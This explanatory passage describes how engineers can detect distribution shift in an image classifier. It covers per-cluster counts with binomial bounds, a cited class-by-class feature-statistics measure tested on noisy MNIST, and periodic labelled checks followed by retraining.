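An engineer can watch for changes by counting how many new images fall into each cluster. A cluster that normally receives 10% of images should get between about 81 and 119 of the next 1,000 in 95% of cases. An engineer who checks many clusters has to allow a wider range to avoid constant false alarms. *PLSP (Pre-hoc Liminal Space Profiling)* (Bansal, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed measure, which compares each feature's mean and spread in the new data with those in the training data, class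 by class. The paper also calls this measure credibility, but it rates a whole data set instead of a single prediction. Adding 40% noise to MNIST digits lowered it from 0.971 to 0.550. Because the measure works class by class, it needs labels, or at least predicted labels, for the new data.

Counting images per cluster needs no labels, but it would miss problems with images that stay in their usual clusters. An engineer should also label a fresh sample from time to time, check the accuracy in each cluster and recount the shares. If the network has become unreliable on the new images, the engineer will have to retrain it and then rebuild the clusters.
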